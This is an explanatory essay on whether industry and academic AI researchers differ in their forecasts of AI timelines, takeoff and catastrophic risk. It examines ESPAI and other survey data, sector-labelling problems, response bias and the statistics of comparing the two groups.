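# How industry and academic AI researchers differ in their forecasts of AI progress and risk

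## What the comparison is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often forecast when AI will match human abilities and what will happen afterwards. Most of them work for a company or a university, and people who follow the field commonly claim that company researchers expect powerful AI sooner than university researchers do and see its dangers differently.

The comparison matters to anyone who reads forecasts, because a forecast is usually reported with the forecaster's employer. Suppose a newspaper quotes an OpenAI scientist who expects AI to run its own research within two years, and a professor who thinks that is decades off. The OpenAI forecast deserves extra weight if company scientists expect rapid progress because they work with systems nobody else has seen, but less weight if they expect it because such companies hire people who already believe in it and pay them in shares.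 Knowing the employer may also be of almost no help, since the two people may have had different milestones in mind, or may differ in age, country and specialty in ways that would have led them to disagree wherever they worked.

### When, how fast and how badly

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a year with a probability. Many timelines come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016, surveying researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked some respondents in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the others how likely the milestone was to be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

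Takeoff is how fast AI improves once it can do much of the work of improving AI. A very fast takeoff is called an "intelligence explosion". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of ESPAI, in which respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents were then asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median (middle) answer was "about even chance".

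That question is about what happens once very capable AI exists, so a person can hold a long timeline and still expect a fast takeoff. Studies also define the term differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, defined an intelligence explosion for their interviewees as AI building better AI, exponentially, until the process no longer needs people. Someone could reasonably expect the tenfold speed-up but doubt that the process will stop needing people.

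Takeoff is no longer a purely hypothetical quantity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) build on this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

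Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or harm of similar scale. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked one group of respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. They asked a second group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

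This is backwards. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be likelier than all the ways put together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. Still, if an estimate doubles when the event gets narrower, it is a rough guess, and a difference of a few points between two groups of guessers deserves some suspicion. (A third group, asked only about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5%.)

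### Every task or every job

AI Impacts defined two milestones for its survey because "powerful AI" is too vague a term to ask about. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, respondents had to consider whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

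HLMI is a demanding standard. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, stresses that "every task" is very different from most tasks, and that the definition covers physical as well as intellectual work. It includes wiring a new house, which the 2023 respondents thought was 17 years away. A person could therefore expect AI to take over most office work by 2030 and still give a late date for HLMI.

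FAOL should be no harder to achieve. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close together. For three rounds of the survey, the table gives the year in which the combined forecast of all respondents reached a 50% chance, as reported in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

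| Survey round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference between the answers about jobs and those about tasks came from the question, not from one group being more sceptical. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for HLMI moved by 13 years. Asking about jobs instead of tasks moved the forecast about five times as far.

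Grace and her colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that, before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a robot surgeon may make full automation seem further away. Grace and her colleagues add in the 2024 preprint that respondents may have taken "occupation" to include physical work and "task" to exclude it, or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. I don't think any of these explanations is so clearly right that the others can be ruled out.

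Even forecasts of the same milestone depend on how the question is asked. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a given chance of arriving put the 50% mark 17 years away, while those asked how likely it was to arrive by a given year put that mark 34 years away.

If company researchers forecast HLMI in one study and professors forecast FAOL in another, their answers will differ by decades even if the two groups agree about everything. Comparing the groups is useful only when both answered the same question in the same form. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* goes further and recommends, with only moderate confidence, merging the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast.

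### Medians, spread and response rates

Survey reports often use medians because a few extreme answers barely move them. On the first extinction question, the median was 5%, but the mean (the ordinary average) was 16.2% because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

The headline years 2047 and 2116 are medians of an averaged forecast, meaning the years when its probability reaches 50%. Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. The analysts fitted a smooth curve through each person's points to estimate the probability that the milestone arrives by any given year, then averaged the curves of all the respondents. The resulting median can differ from the date that the middle respondent would have named. It also leaves out the early part of the curve. The 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2047 but was already at 10% by 2027.

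The late part of the curve is less reliable. Half the people asked about FAOL gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the 2116 date, 93 years off, depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. It is probably safer to read it as "a very long time" than as a specific year.

Spread is how far the answers lie from one another. The middle half of the answers to that first extinction question covered 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median. If the medians for company and university researchers differed by two or three points, the two groups would still overlap almost completely, and knowing someone's employer would hardly help in guessing their answer. A large sample does not reduce the spread. Grace and her colleagues could estimate the average forecast more precisely in 2023 than in 2022 because they had more respondents, but they warn that the respondents had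 not converged.

The 2023 survey received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The 2016 survey had a somewhat higher rate of 21%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports replies from 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted.

A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and sending a vague invitation that didn't mention risk. According to its *FAQ*, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is decent evidence that worried people did not dominate the survey, but weaker evidence against a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises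 the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do.

If enthusiasts at companies answer a survey while enthusiasts at universities are too busy, the results will show a gap between industry and academia even if the two groups hold the same views. The overall response rate won't reveal this problem. Samples with similar response rates can also differ in how well they represent researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, about 14%, which is close to ESPAI's response rate. But they found some of their interviewees through professional connections and recommendations from earlier interviewees, which is a sensible way to collect arguments but doesn't give a reliable estimate of what the whole profession thinks.

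### Three comparisons under one name

The broadest version of the claim compares industry researchers, who work mainly for companies, with academic researchers, who work mainly for universities. Industry in this sense includes a bank's fraud-detection team and a two-person start-up as well as OpenAI, and most industry researchers have never trained a leading model.

A narrower version of the comparison is between frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general models, and everyone else. Field and colleagues counted only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies. Their 25 interviewees included seven current and four former researchers from such companies, nine academics, two people at non-profits and three from the rest of industry. They were right to separate the last three, because a scientist at another technology firm may have no more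 access to unreleased frontier models than a professor has.

The choice of comparison group also matters. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic staff with those of US adults. A difference between those groups could come from working at a frontier company or from knowing a lot about AI, which computer science professors also do, so it cannot settle whether company researchers and academics disagree.

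Chief executives make the forecasts that most people hear, and they make them while raising money. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while their companies have to find another $20 billion every year and keep investors happy. A chief executive's forecast is therefore poor evidence of what the research staff believe. Todd (2026) scores the predictions of company leaders and AI researchers separately in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Other sources combine the two groups. For example, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on automated AI research signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those employees.

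The 20-year gap between a chief executive's promise of powerful AI in 2027 and the ESPAI date of 2047 does not measure how much more bullish industry is than academia, though a journalist could easily report it that way. The chief executive of a frontier company is not a typical employee, and the company itself is not typical of industry. "Powerful AI" is also different from HLMI, and the ESPAI respondents were conference authors, many of whom work in industry.

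### How the work came apart

The distinction between industry and academia mattered much less in 2012. That year, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI, on two graphics cards made for video games. Companies then hired many of the leading academics, and the models became too expensive for universities to train. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 in 2020. Companies now have most of the computing power, and their frontier researchers train the largest models and see the results before release. Academics more often study others' models, train smaller ones, or work on theory and applications.

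### The order of the steps

To judge the claim, we first have to decide who counts as industry and who as academic, which is awkward because some researchers hold posts in both. We then look at surveys that ask for dates and probabilities, including ESPAI's breakdown by sector, followed by surveys that ask for opinions. There is less evidence about staff at frontier AI companies, and it needs separate treatment. Finally, we need to check whether any gap remains after controlling for the other ways in which the groups differ.

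Named individuals have also given their views in open letters and in the dispute over extinction risk among winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The next question is why industry and academic forecasts might differ. Academics may lack the computing power to see what is coming, and company staff may have inside knowledge or may mostly have been listening to each other. The last step is to score the forecasts that can be checked against events since 2019.

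## Deciding who counts as industry and who as academic

Jared Kaplan co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer. He is also still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins University, according to BCG (2026), a consultancy. Anyone working from a list of professors might mistakenly classify his forecasts as academic. Many other researchers are harder to classify, and a comparison between the sectors depends on which group they are put in.

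### Ways to assign a sector

The simplest method is to ask people where they work. They know about their second jobs and recent moves, which outsiders often don't know about. But if the question allows only one answer, someone with two posts may name the more prestigious one instead of the one where they spend most of their time.

A survey team that already has a mailing list can instead classify people by email address with little extra work. But a university address shows only that its owner had a university account at some point, and people may keep using it after they leave. A Gmail address doesn't show where its owner works.

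A third method uses the affiliations printed on papers. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) searched 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019 for words such as "University" and "Google". Papers with both academic and industry affiliations were classed as mixed. Hagendorff and Meding acknowledge that they could not detect an author who held two posts but printed only one.

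The choice of search words matters too. Their industry list includes the Vector Institute in Toronto, although *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the institute gets only about a third of its money from industry and most of the rest from governments. The list leaves out OpenAI, so a paper by OpenAI and the University of California would have counted as purely academic. This does little harm to a study of broad trends across thousands of papers, but it would be a serious error in a study of frontier companies.

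Payroll records can be used to classify researchers without relying on what they choose to print in their papers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers and assigned each to the sector of their highest-paying job. By 2019, 68% of the researchers worked in industry, but industry produced only 32% of the papers. Researchers who moved from a university to a company were publishing about 64% fewer papers three years later, relative to those who moved between universities.

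Recruiting respondents from conference papers, as AI Impacts does for ESPAI, tends to miss company researchers. Those it does reach come disproportionately from teams that still publish.

Akcigit and colleagues use payroll data and define industry as every employer outside higher education, so a professor who leaves for a hospital counts as having joined industry. The payroll records also omit most consulting fees.

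### Posts in two places

In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, was promoting what it called dual affiliation, in which professors split their time between the company and their university. It had hired at least a dozen AI researchers on these terms, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). One was Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, who spent 80% of his time at the company. Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, and two other computer scientists objected that dual affiliation harmed students and held back research.

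Joint appointments make it hard to assign researchers to a sector. LeCun worked more hours in industry than at his university, but a survey team that found him on the university's website would have classified him as an academic.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let established academics keep part-time university posts in the years before ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reports. Professors disagree about whether these arrangements have since become rarer.

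Some professors now join companies while on leave. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on academic leave in March 2026, according to Zhang (2026), who relayed reporting by The Information for a Chinese financial news site. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects that most colleagues who take leave to work at AI companies will stay there. If he is right, such leave often ends in resignation, and it makes little sense to keep classifying these people as academics.

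Dual posts are common enough to affect a survey. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. These figures overstate ties to AI companies because some of the second jobs were elsewhere, but understate them because consulting work is missing. The Atlantic made a rough count of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026).

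### Company money in universities

A professor with no company job may still depend on company money. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the research funding of 149, of whom 52% had received a grant or award directly from a "Big Tech" company, which in their definition included OpenAI. When they counted any financial tie at any stage of a career, including a company-funded PhD or an internship, the figure rose to 84% of the professors they could classify.

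The 52% excludes 118 professors whose funding is unknown. Including them, the share could be anywhere from 29%, if none had received a company grant, to 73%, if all had. The four departments are also rich and famous, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them to all academics.

Counts based on papers are much lower. Hagendorff and Meding found a company's name in the acknowledgements of roughly 15–20% of purely academic papers. Only three of the more than ten thousand papers they searched had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) puts the share of papers at top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 with Big Tech funding at 10%. That count required an acknowledgement of direct funding, whereas Hagendorff and Meding's search would also have included papers that only thanked someone who worked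 at a company.

The share of academic work with industry ties could be 10% or 84%, depending on what counts as a tie. The broadest definition is useless for sorting forecasters, because it would leave almost no academics at those four departments. It would also group a professor who once had a Microsoft fellowship with someone training OpenAI's next model.

Industry funding could still influence what professors believe. Abdalla and Abdalla worry about repeated friendly exposure to a company's outlook, though they don't claim that a past grant necessarily changes anyone's views. It makes sense to record funding separately and check whether professors with industry funding forecast differently from those without it.

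### How fast the labels go out of date

A correct label may soon be out of date because researchers change jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

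If 3.4% of academics leave for industry each year, about 16% of the people on a five-year-old list of academics would have left. At the rate for those under 40, the share would be about 29%. Some would have returned, but an old list would still put many people in the wrong group.

Conference authors may be especially likely to move. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of those firms more strongly than a move to academia.

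New PhDs mostly start in industry, although less often than they did a few years ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for the United States and Canada:

| New AI PhDs | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined companies | 280 | 288 |
| Joined universities | 79 | 145 |
| Share joining companies | 77% | 65% |

The shares cover graduates who entered industry, academia or government. Including those who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else lowers the 2024 figure to about 63%. Companies hired almost the same number of new PhDs in both years, but industry's share fell because universities hired many more.

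### Splitting up "industry"

The main reason to separate frontier companies from the rest of industry is their early access to new models. Frazier and Chandar (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's staff have models months ahead of the public ones.

Combining frontier researchers with the rest of industry can hide a large difference. If frontier researchers expect a milestone ten years earlier than everyone else but make up only 5% of an industry sample, they bring the industry average forward by just half a year. The survey would correctly show that the industry and academic averages barely differ, but a reader could wrongly conclude that OpenAI's researchers make much the same forecasts as professors.

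Size and age are poor ways to pick out the frontier companies. Akcigit and colleagues separate "incumbents", with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business, from other firms. This suits their study, which found that after 2017 the rate at which young academics moved to incumbents rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while the rate for other firms stayed flat. But OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, would fall into the same class as a two-person start-up. A study of forecasts needs a list of frontier companies by name, as Field and colleagues had for their interviews.

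Start-ups need their own category because their staff vary so much. Some have never worked on a large model, while others work at what Fortune (2026) calls "neo labs", well-funded young companies such as the one started by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. A researcher at a neo lab may have years of experience at a frontier company but no longer see its unreleased models.

People also move between companies. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A survey that recorded only "industry" would miss these moves, even though going from Apple to OpenAI may change what a researcher knows about frontier AI more than going from a university to Apple.

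Safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from advanced AI, also need separate treatment, because many chose the work when they already thought the danger was serious. They can do it at companies, universities or non-profits, and some change sector to do it. ifanr reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires.

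Suppose safety researchers put catastrophic risk at 30% on average and all other researchers put it at 5%, whether they work at companies or universities. If safety researchers are 20% of the company sample and 4% of the university sample, the average is 10% for companies and 6% for universities. Company researchers look more worried, even though nobody's answer depends on their employer. This is a composition effect, a gap that comes from the mix of people in each group. Reporting safety researchers separately would reveal it.

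Companies also employ experts who aren't AI researchers. In 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Their forecasts may be useful, but a survey of company staff that includes these economists covers more than AI researchers.

### What mislabelling does to a gap

Suppose that company researchers expect a milestone in 15 years on average and academics expect it in 25, so the true gap is 10 years. Now suppose that 15% of the people labelled "industry" are really academics, and 25% of those labelled "academic" really work in industry. If the misplaced people hold typical views for their true sector, the averages become:

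- labelled industry: 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 25 = 16.5 years
- labelled academic: 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 15 = 22.5 years

The observed gap is 6 years. In general, if a share *a* of the industry group and a share *b* of the academic group are in the wrong place, then

observed gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true gap.

The errors move each group's average towards the other's, so their effects add up. Here 1 − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.6, so a 10-year gap shrinks to 6 years. If *a* and *b* added up to 1, the gap would vanish, and if they added up to more than 1, it would change sign.

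The share *a* is the proportion of people labelled "industry" who are actually academics. When one group is much larger than the other, this can be very different from the chance that a given academic gets the wrong label. If 5% of 1,000 academics and 5% of 200 company researchers are mislabelled, the industry group contains 190 company researchers and 50 academics, so *a* is about 21%. The academic group contains 10 company researchers among 960 people, so *b* is about 1%.

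The formula fails if the misplaced people have unusual forecasts for their sector. For example, suppose 80 of 100 company researchers expect a milestone in 15 years, and the other 20, who also hold professorships, expect it in 35. The company average is 19 years. If 80 full-time professors expect the milestone in 25 years, the true gap is 6 years. Putting the 20 people with dual posts in the academic group changes the averages to 15 and 27 years, which doubles the gap to 12. If those 20 had expected the milestone in 5 years instead, the true gap would have been 12 years, and the same error would have made it look like 6.

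Labels that depend on researchers' opinions are worse still. Among researchers who hold both a university and a company post, sceptics may prefer to sign as professors and enthusiasts as company scientists. That could produce a gap between the sectors even if views did not otherwise differ between them.

The formula applies to means, not medians. It works for the percentage of people who agree with a statement, which is a kind of mean, and for the average probability that a group gives to HLMI arriving by a particular year. The year in which that average reaches 50% need not move in proportion to the average, so dividing a gap between two such dates by 0.6 won't reliably recover the true gap.

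### A coding rule

A new survey could avoid most of these problems with a few extra questions, all about the respondent's situation on the day they answer.

1. Assign the sector by where the person does most of their work, whatever their title. Kaplan is industry, and so was LeCun in 2018. Put non-profits, government and hospitals in a category called "other".
2. Mark as dual anyone who also spends at least a day a week working for the other sector. Run the comparison with these people in their main sector, then without them. If the result changes much, report both.
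3. Divide industry into frontier companies, other large firms and start-ups, using a list of frontier companies fixed before anyone sees the answers. Ask separately whether the person uses unreleased frontier models, since plenty of people at Google or Meta may not.
4. Mark safety researchers in every sector, and report results with and without them.
5. Record company grants, shares and past employers, but don't use them to assign the sector.

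Published surveys usually give one label per person, and readers can't recode the answers. If the survey reports means, they can still try plausible error rates in the formula. If 10% of each group is mislabeled, a reported gap of 2 years implies a true gap of 2.5. A true gap of 10 years would require 40% of each group to be mislabeled, which is hard to believe unless the labels are very old or were assigned very carelessly.

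## Reading surveys that ask for dates and probabilities

The largest survey of AI researchers, ESPAI, shows no gap between the sectors on extinction risk. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer in the 2023 round was 5% among both company researchers and academics. They don't publish forecast dates by sector, though, so the survey isn't a direct test of the more common claim that company researchers expect powerful AI sooner. The best published evidence on that claim is weak and comes from a much smaller survey in 2019.

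### Who answers ESPAI, and which questions

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers that had appeared in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. The 2022 round had covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and a random half of their authors. Widening the pool barely affected the forecasts for HLMI, since authors from the two original conferences gave a date within about three months of everyone else's. For FAOL the two groups were six years apart, a small difference in a forecast that runs 93 years ahead.

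To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Nearly everyone, 2,704 people, said how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, but only 1,714 gave dates for HLMI, 774 gave dates for FAOL, and about 300 answered each question on the intelligence explosion. These groups are large enough to describe the respondents as a whole, but splitting them by sector can leave small subgroups. If one respondent in five worked in industry, about 60 industry researchers would have answered each question on the intelligence explosion.

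Many of the academics in these surveys are students. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. A third of the respondents were still working on a PhD, and about 80% worked in academia, so if every student counted as an academic, students made up roughly 40% of the academic group. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI had spent a median of only five years in their area of AI.

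### The published split

In ESPAI's main question about consequences, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives the median for each effect, as published by Grace and colleagues.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
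| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The columns add up to less than 100% because each row's median is calculated separately. For the same reason, adding the first two rows doesn't show that the typical company researcher gives a 42.75% chance to a good outcome.

Company researchers give slightly higher probabilities to good outcomes than academics do, but the two groups give similar probabilities to bad ones. This doesn't fit the idea that industry plays down the worst case, or the idea that people who work closer to the technology are more frightened by it.

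The small difference in the first two rows could easily be chance. Hardly anyone would choose 12.75% as a probability, but with an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, so answers of 10.5% and 15% would produce it. In that case, a few more industry respondents could have moved the median to 10% or 15%. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so medians move in steps, and the difference between 25% and 30% is a single step.

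How seriously to take a one-step difference depends on how many people each column describes, which the paper doesn't report. To check separately who had replied, the team looked up a random sample of 369 respondents online and made a best guess at where each worked. If the sector medians come from those 369 people and a quarter of them were in industry, the industry column would describe about 92 people. The true industry median could then plausibly lie anywhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their answers, a range that might well include both 10% and 15%.

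The 5% medians for extinction come from survey questions that asked about it directly. These questions had three different wordings, and Grace and colleagues don't say which one they used to compare industry and academia, or whether they pooled all three.

Two sectors can also have the same median when one has more people who are very worried. If 10% of academics and 20% of company researchers put the risk at 80%, and everyone else says 5%, both medians are 5%, but the means are 12.5% and 20%. Publishing the mean for each sector, or the share of each sector above 10%, would show whether the sectors differ in this way. It's quite possible that they do, since the mean for all respondents to the first wording was more than three times the median.

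Two tables in the appendix that contains the sector medians appear to conflict. In one, 71% of the respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, so the median for that group must be above 10%. The table with the sector figures lists it as 5%. Unless the two tables define the group differently, one of them is wrong. The error need not affect the figures for industry and academia, and Grace and colleagues have released anonymised answers, which should help others check.

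### Dates by sector

Grace and colleagues break down the HLMI forecasts by where respondents took their first degree, how long they had worked in the field and how many citations they had. They don't publish a breakdown by sector for HLMI, FAOL or any of the intelligence explosion questions.

The team does provide indirect evidence about HLMI. It compared the background information it had collected, including whether respondents worked in industry or academia, with their views on when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out. Most of these factors had no statistically significant association with the answers, and the exceptions the team names are gender and region of education. If the sectors had differed significantly on dates, the team would presumably have reported it.

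A result that is "not significant" can still be consistent with a large gap, and the 2019 survey gives some idea of how large. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors and received 524 responses, of which 289 contained usable dates for human-level machine intelligence. They used a regression, which estimates how an answer varies with one characteristic while holding others fixed. It modeled the logarithm of the time until the year by which a respondent gave the milestone a 50% chance. Taking logarithms keeps a few very long answers, such as "500 years", from dominating the result.

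In the fullest version of the model, the coefficient for working in academia was 0.176, with a standard error of 0.177. A logarithmic coefficient has to be converted before it means much:

- best estimate: *e*^0.176 ≈ 1.19, so academics expected a wait about 19% longer than otherwise similar people outside academia
- 95% interval: *e*^(0.176 ± 1.96 × 0.177), which runs from about 0.84 to 1.69

If a company researcher expected the milestone in 40 years, the best estimate for a comparable academic would be 48 years, but the data would be consistent with anything from 34 to 67 years. A simpler model that left out age, gender, region and the form of the question gave a difference of only 9%, also with a wide interval.

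The best estimate is therefore in the direction of the popular claim. But the survey was too small to distinguish a gap of zero from one of twenty years, so it is about equally wrong to cite it as proof that the sectors agree or that they disagree.

One reason for the imprecision is that few people in the sample worked only in industry. Of all respondents to the 2019 survey, 80% worked in academia and 35% in industry. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% worked in both. The model has a single variable for having an academic workplace, and people with two posts probably counted as academics. If 20% of the 289 people who gave dates had no academic post, the comparison group had about 58 members.

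The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the ESPAI team could have missed in 2023. Its comparison of HLMI dates by citation count covered 229 people. If its comparison by sector was about as large, and answers varied as much as in 2019, a difference would have been statistically significant only if one group's predicted wait was at least 40% longer than the other's. For a milestone 24 years away, that is about ten years, so a five-year gap between industry and academia would probably have gone unnoticed.

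AI Impacts has since run another round. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the 2024 survey and summarizes respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" describes the sample as a whole. The overall date would become earlier whether both sectors changed their minds together or academics caught up with what company researchers already believed.

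### The intelligence explosion

A split by sector would be especially useful for the questions on takeoff, because two people can agree about when HLMI will arrive and disagree completely about the following five years. Besides asking about the feedback argument, to which the median answer was "about even chance", the ESPAI team asked two groups of respondents to imagine the world after HLMI:

| Median probability in 2023 | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
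|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth in the pace of technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability. Four of the five medians, including the one for the feedback argument, were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The fifth, the probability that AI would be vastly better than humans after 30 years, rose from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022.

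It is a little odd that researchers' views about what would follow HLMI didn't change between 2022 and 2023, when their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. People may learn more from new AI systems about when HLMI will arrive than about what happens next. Or many respondents may never have thought about the question and may have just chosen a number that sounded reasonable. If so, comparing sectors would be informative only among people who had thought about it, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

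Researchers may also have a poor sense of what their colleagues believe. The ESPAI team asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much" while only 10% answered "a lot". Yet the individual forecasts were spread over many decades, so at least some of those who thought they were close to the typical view must have been far from it. There is therefore reason to be sceptical when a researcher says what "people in industry" or "most academics" expect.

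### Company researchers reply less often

Industry researchers are underrepresented among ESPAI respondents. When Grace and colleagues compared the 369 respondents they had looked up with 589 people who had not replied, industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. This was the largest difference they found on any characteristic. The 2024 preprint instead gives the 61% figure as how likely industry researchers were to respond compared with the average person contacted. The two descriptions nearly agree, since with an overall response rate of 15%, either means that 9% or 10% of industry researchers replied.

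The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had almost the same problem, since people who worked outside academia were less likely to answer. They made up about 20% of those who answered and 32% of those who didn't.

A shortage of company researchers among respondents has only a modest effect on the overall forecast. Suppose that 30% of the people who ignored the ESPAI invitation worked in industry. Industry would then make up about 18% of respondents but 28% of everyone contacted. If company researchers expected HLMI ten years earlier than academics on average, raising their weight from 18% to 28% would make the overall average one year earlier.

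The shortage of replies from company researchers matters more for a comparison between the sectors, because nobody knows whether those who replied are typical of the 90% who didn't. They might have more time to spare, or work at companies that are relaxed about what their staff say. PhD students were more likely to reply. They made up 33% of respondents in 2019 but only 20% of non-respondents, and the $50 that AI Impacts offered in 2023 probably appealed more to students than to well-paid engineers.

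The ESPAI team can reasonably defend the survey as a whole. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. By that standard, the survey's 15% response rate is respectable. The team tested the payment on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially and then offered it to everybody. People who started the survey also rarely skipped questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it, and 90% answered even the most frequently skipped one, about automating the work of AI researchers.

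These facts make it unlikely that a small group of enthusiasts or alarmists produced the headline results, but they don't show whether the industry respondents are representative of industry researchers. To find out, the team would have to compare company researchers who replied with those who didn't, ideally by employer and seniority, or follow up with a random sample of non-respondents until most of them answered.

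### How far the wording moves the answers

The form of the question affects forecast dates much more clearly than the respondent's employer does. In the 2019 regression that put the academic wait 19% longer, the wait was about 43% shorter when respondents were asked for the years in which the milestone would reach set probabilities than when they were asked for its probability after set numbers of years. (The paper says 57% shorter, apparently because it treats the logarithmic coefficient of −0.570 as a percentage.) The effect of question form was the only result in the fullest model that Zhang and colleagues described as significant, and they warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of things they tested.

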